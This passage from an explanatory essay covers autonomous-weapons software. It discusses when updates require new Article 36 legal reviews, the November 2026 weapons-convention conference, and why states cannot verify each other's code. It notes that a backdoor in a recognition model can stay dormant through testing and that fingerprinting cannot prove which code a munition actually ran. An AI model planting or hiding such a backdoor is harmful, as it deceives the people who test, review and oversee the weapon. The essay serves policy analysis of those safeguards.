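It is sensible not to repeat a thorough review until the software changes materially, but it is hard to decide which changes are material. The alteration in Juniper's firewalls was a single number, and few officials under pressure would have ordered a new review for it.

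Good design can ease the conflict between speed and testing because it speeds up development with much less loss of safety than shortening the tests. The example munition has seven parts, and if each could affect all the others, testers would have to consider six connections whenever one part changed. If the recognition model is isolated and has only two permitted channels, they can concentrate on the model and those two channels. GAO similarly argues that programmes would deliver faster if they began with mature technology and developed the rest separately, and the Pentagon agreed with that recommendation.

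### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Reviewers generally judge a weapon by its normal, expected use. They might ask how often a munition mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle, because a weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target is unlawful. They would rely on test results, which would not reveal a backdoor that stayed dormant during testing. Article 36 doesn't require states to look for sabotage or to publish their review findings.

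Software updates raise the question of when a weapon becomes new. If an army retrains the recognition model every month, a single legal review before purchase covers only the first version. A full review of every update would be slow, so states will probably want a rule about which changes require one. Under the American counter-drone memo, lawyers should generally complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough time to apply the law to known facts, but not to discover much about the software.

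### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many countries had wanted one.

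The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had called for negotiations in October.

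The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States in particular of preventing stronger language. A binding text by 2028 therefore looks unlikely unless those governments change their position.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. A munition with a hidden backdoor is unpredictable to its owner, who believes it is predictable. A ban could require states to test their weapons more thoroughly, but it would not eliminate flaws that good tests miss.

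### Whether one state could verify another's software

Arms control inspectors can count and measure missiles. Inspecting software would be much harder, because the same munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on one setting. A country could show inspectors a version that requires an operator's approval, then change the setting after they leave.

A would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, because inspectors who read the code might find flaws that their own country could use in a war. Even if A gave them everything, they would face all the limits of code review, and A's programmers could have written the code to deceive them.

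Cryptography solves part of the problem. A state could calculate a digital fingerprint of its software and deposit it with an international body. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the code, and nobody knows a feasible way to produce a different file with the same fingerprint. If a munition later hit a bus, the state could show the code to investigators, who would check that it matched the fingerprint. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed something similar in 2013 for records of individual attacks. States would keep sealed data showing that a person had approved each attack, and could later prove that nobody had altered the data.

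Such a scheme shows that A has not changed a file since depositing it, but not that the munition was running that file. To check that, investigators would have to read the munition's memory directly, because compromised software could report the expected fingerprint. There may be little memory left to read after the warhead explodes. A could also have staged the record of an approval before sealing it.

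With present methods, no state could confirm that another's weapons were free of backdoors, or even that those weapons could not select targets by themselves. States could verify narrower promises. If two states agreed to use autonomous munitions only in declared zones and away from towns, observers could check where the wreckage lay without seeing any code.
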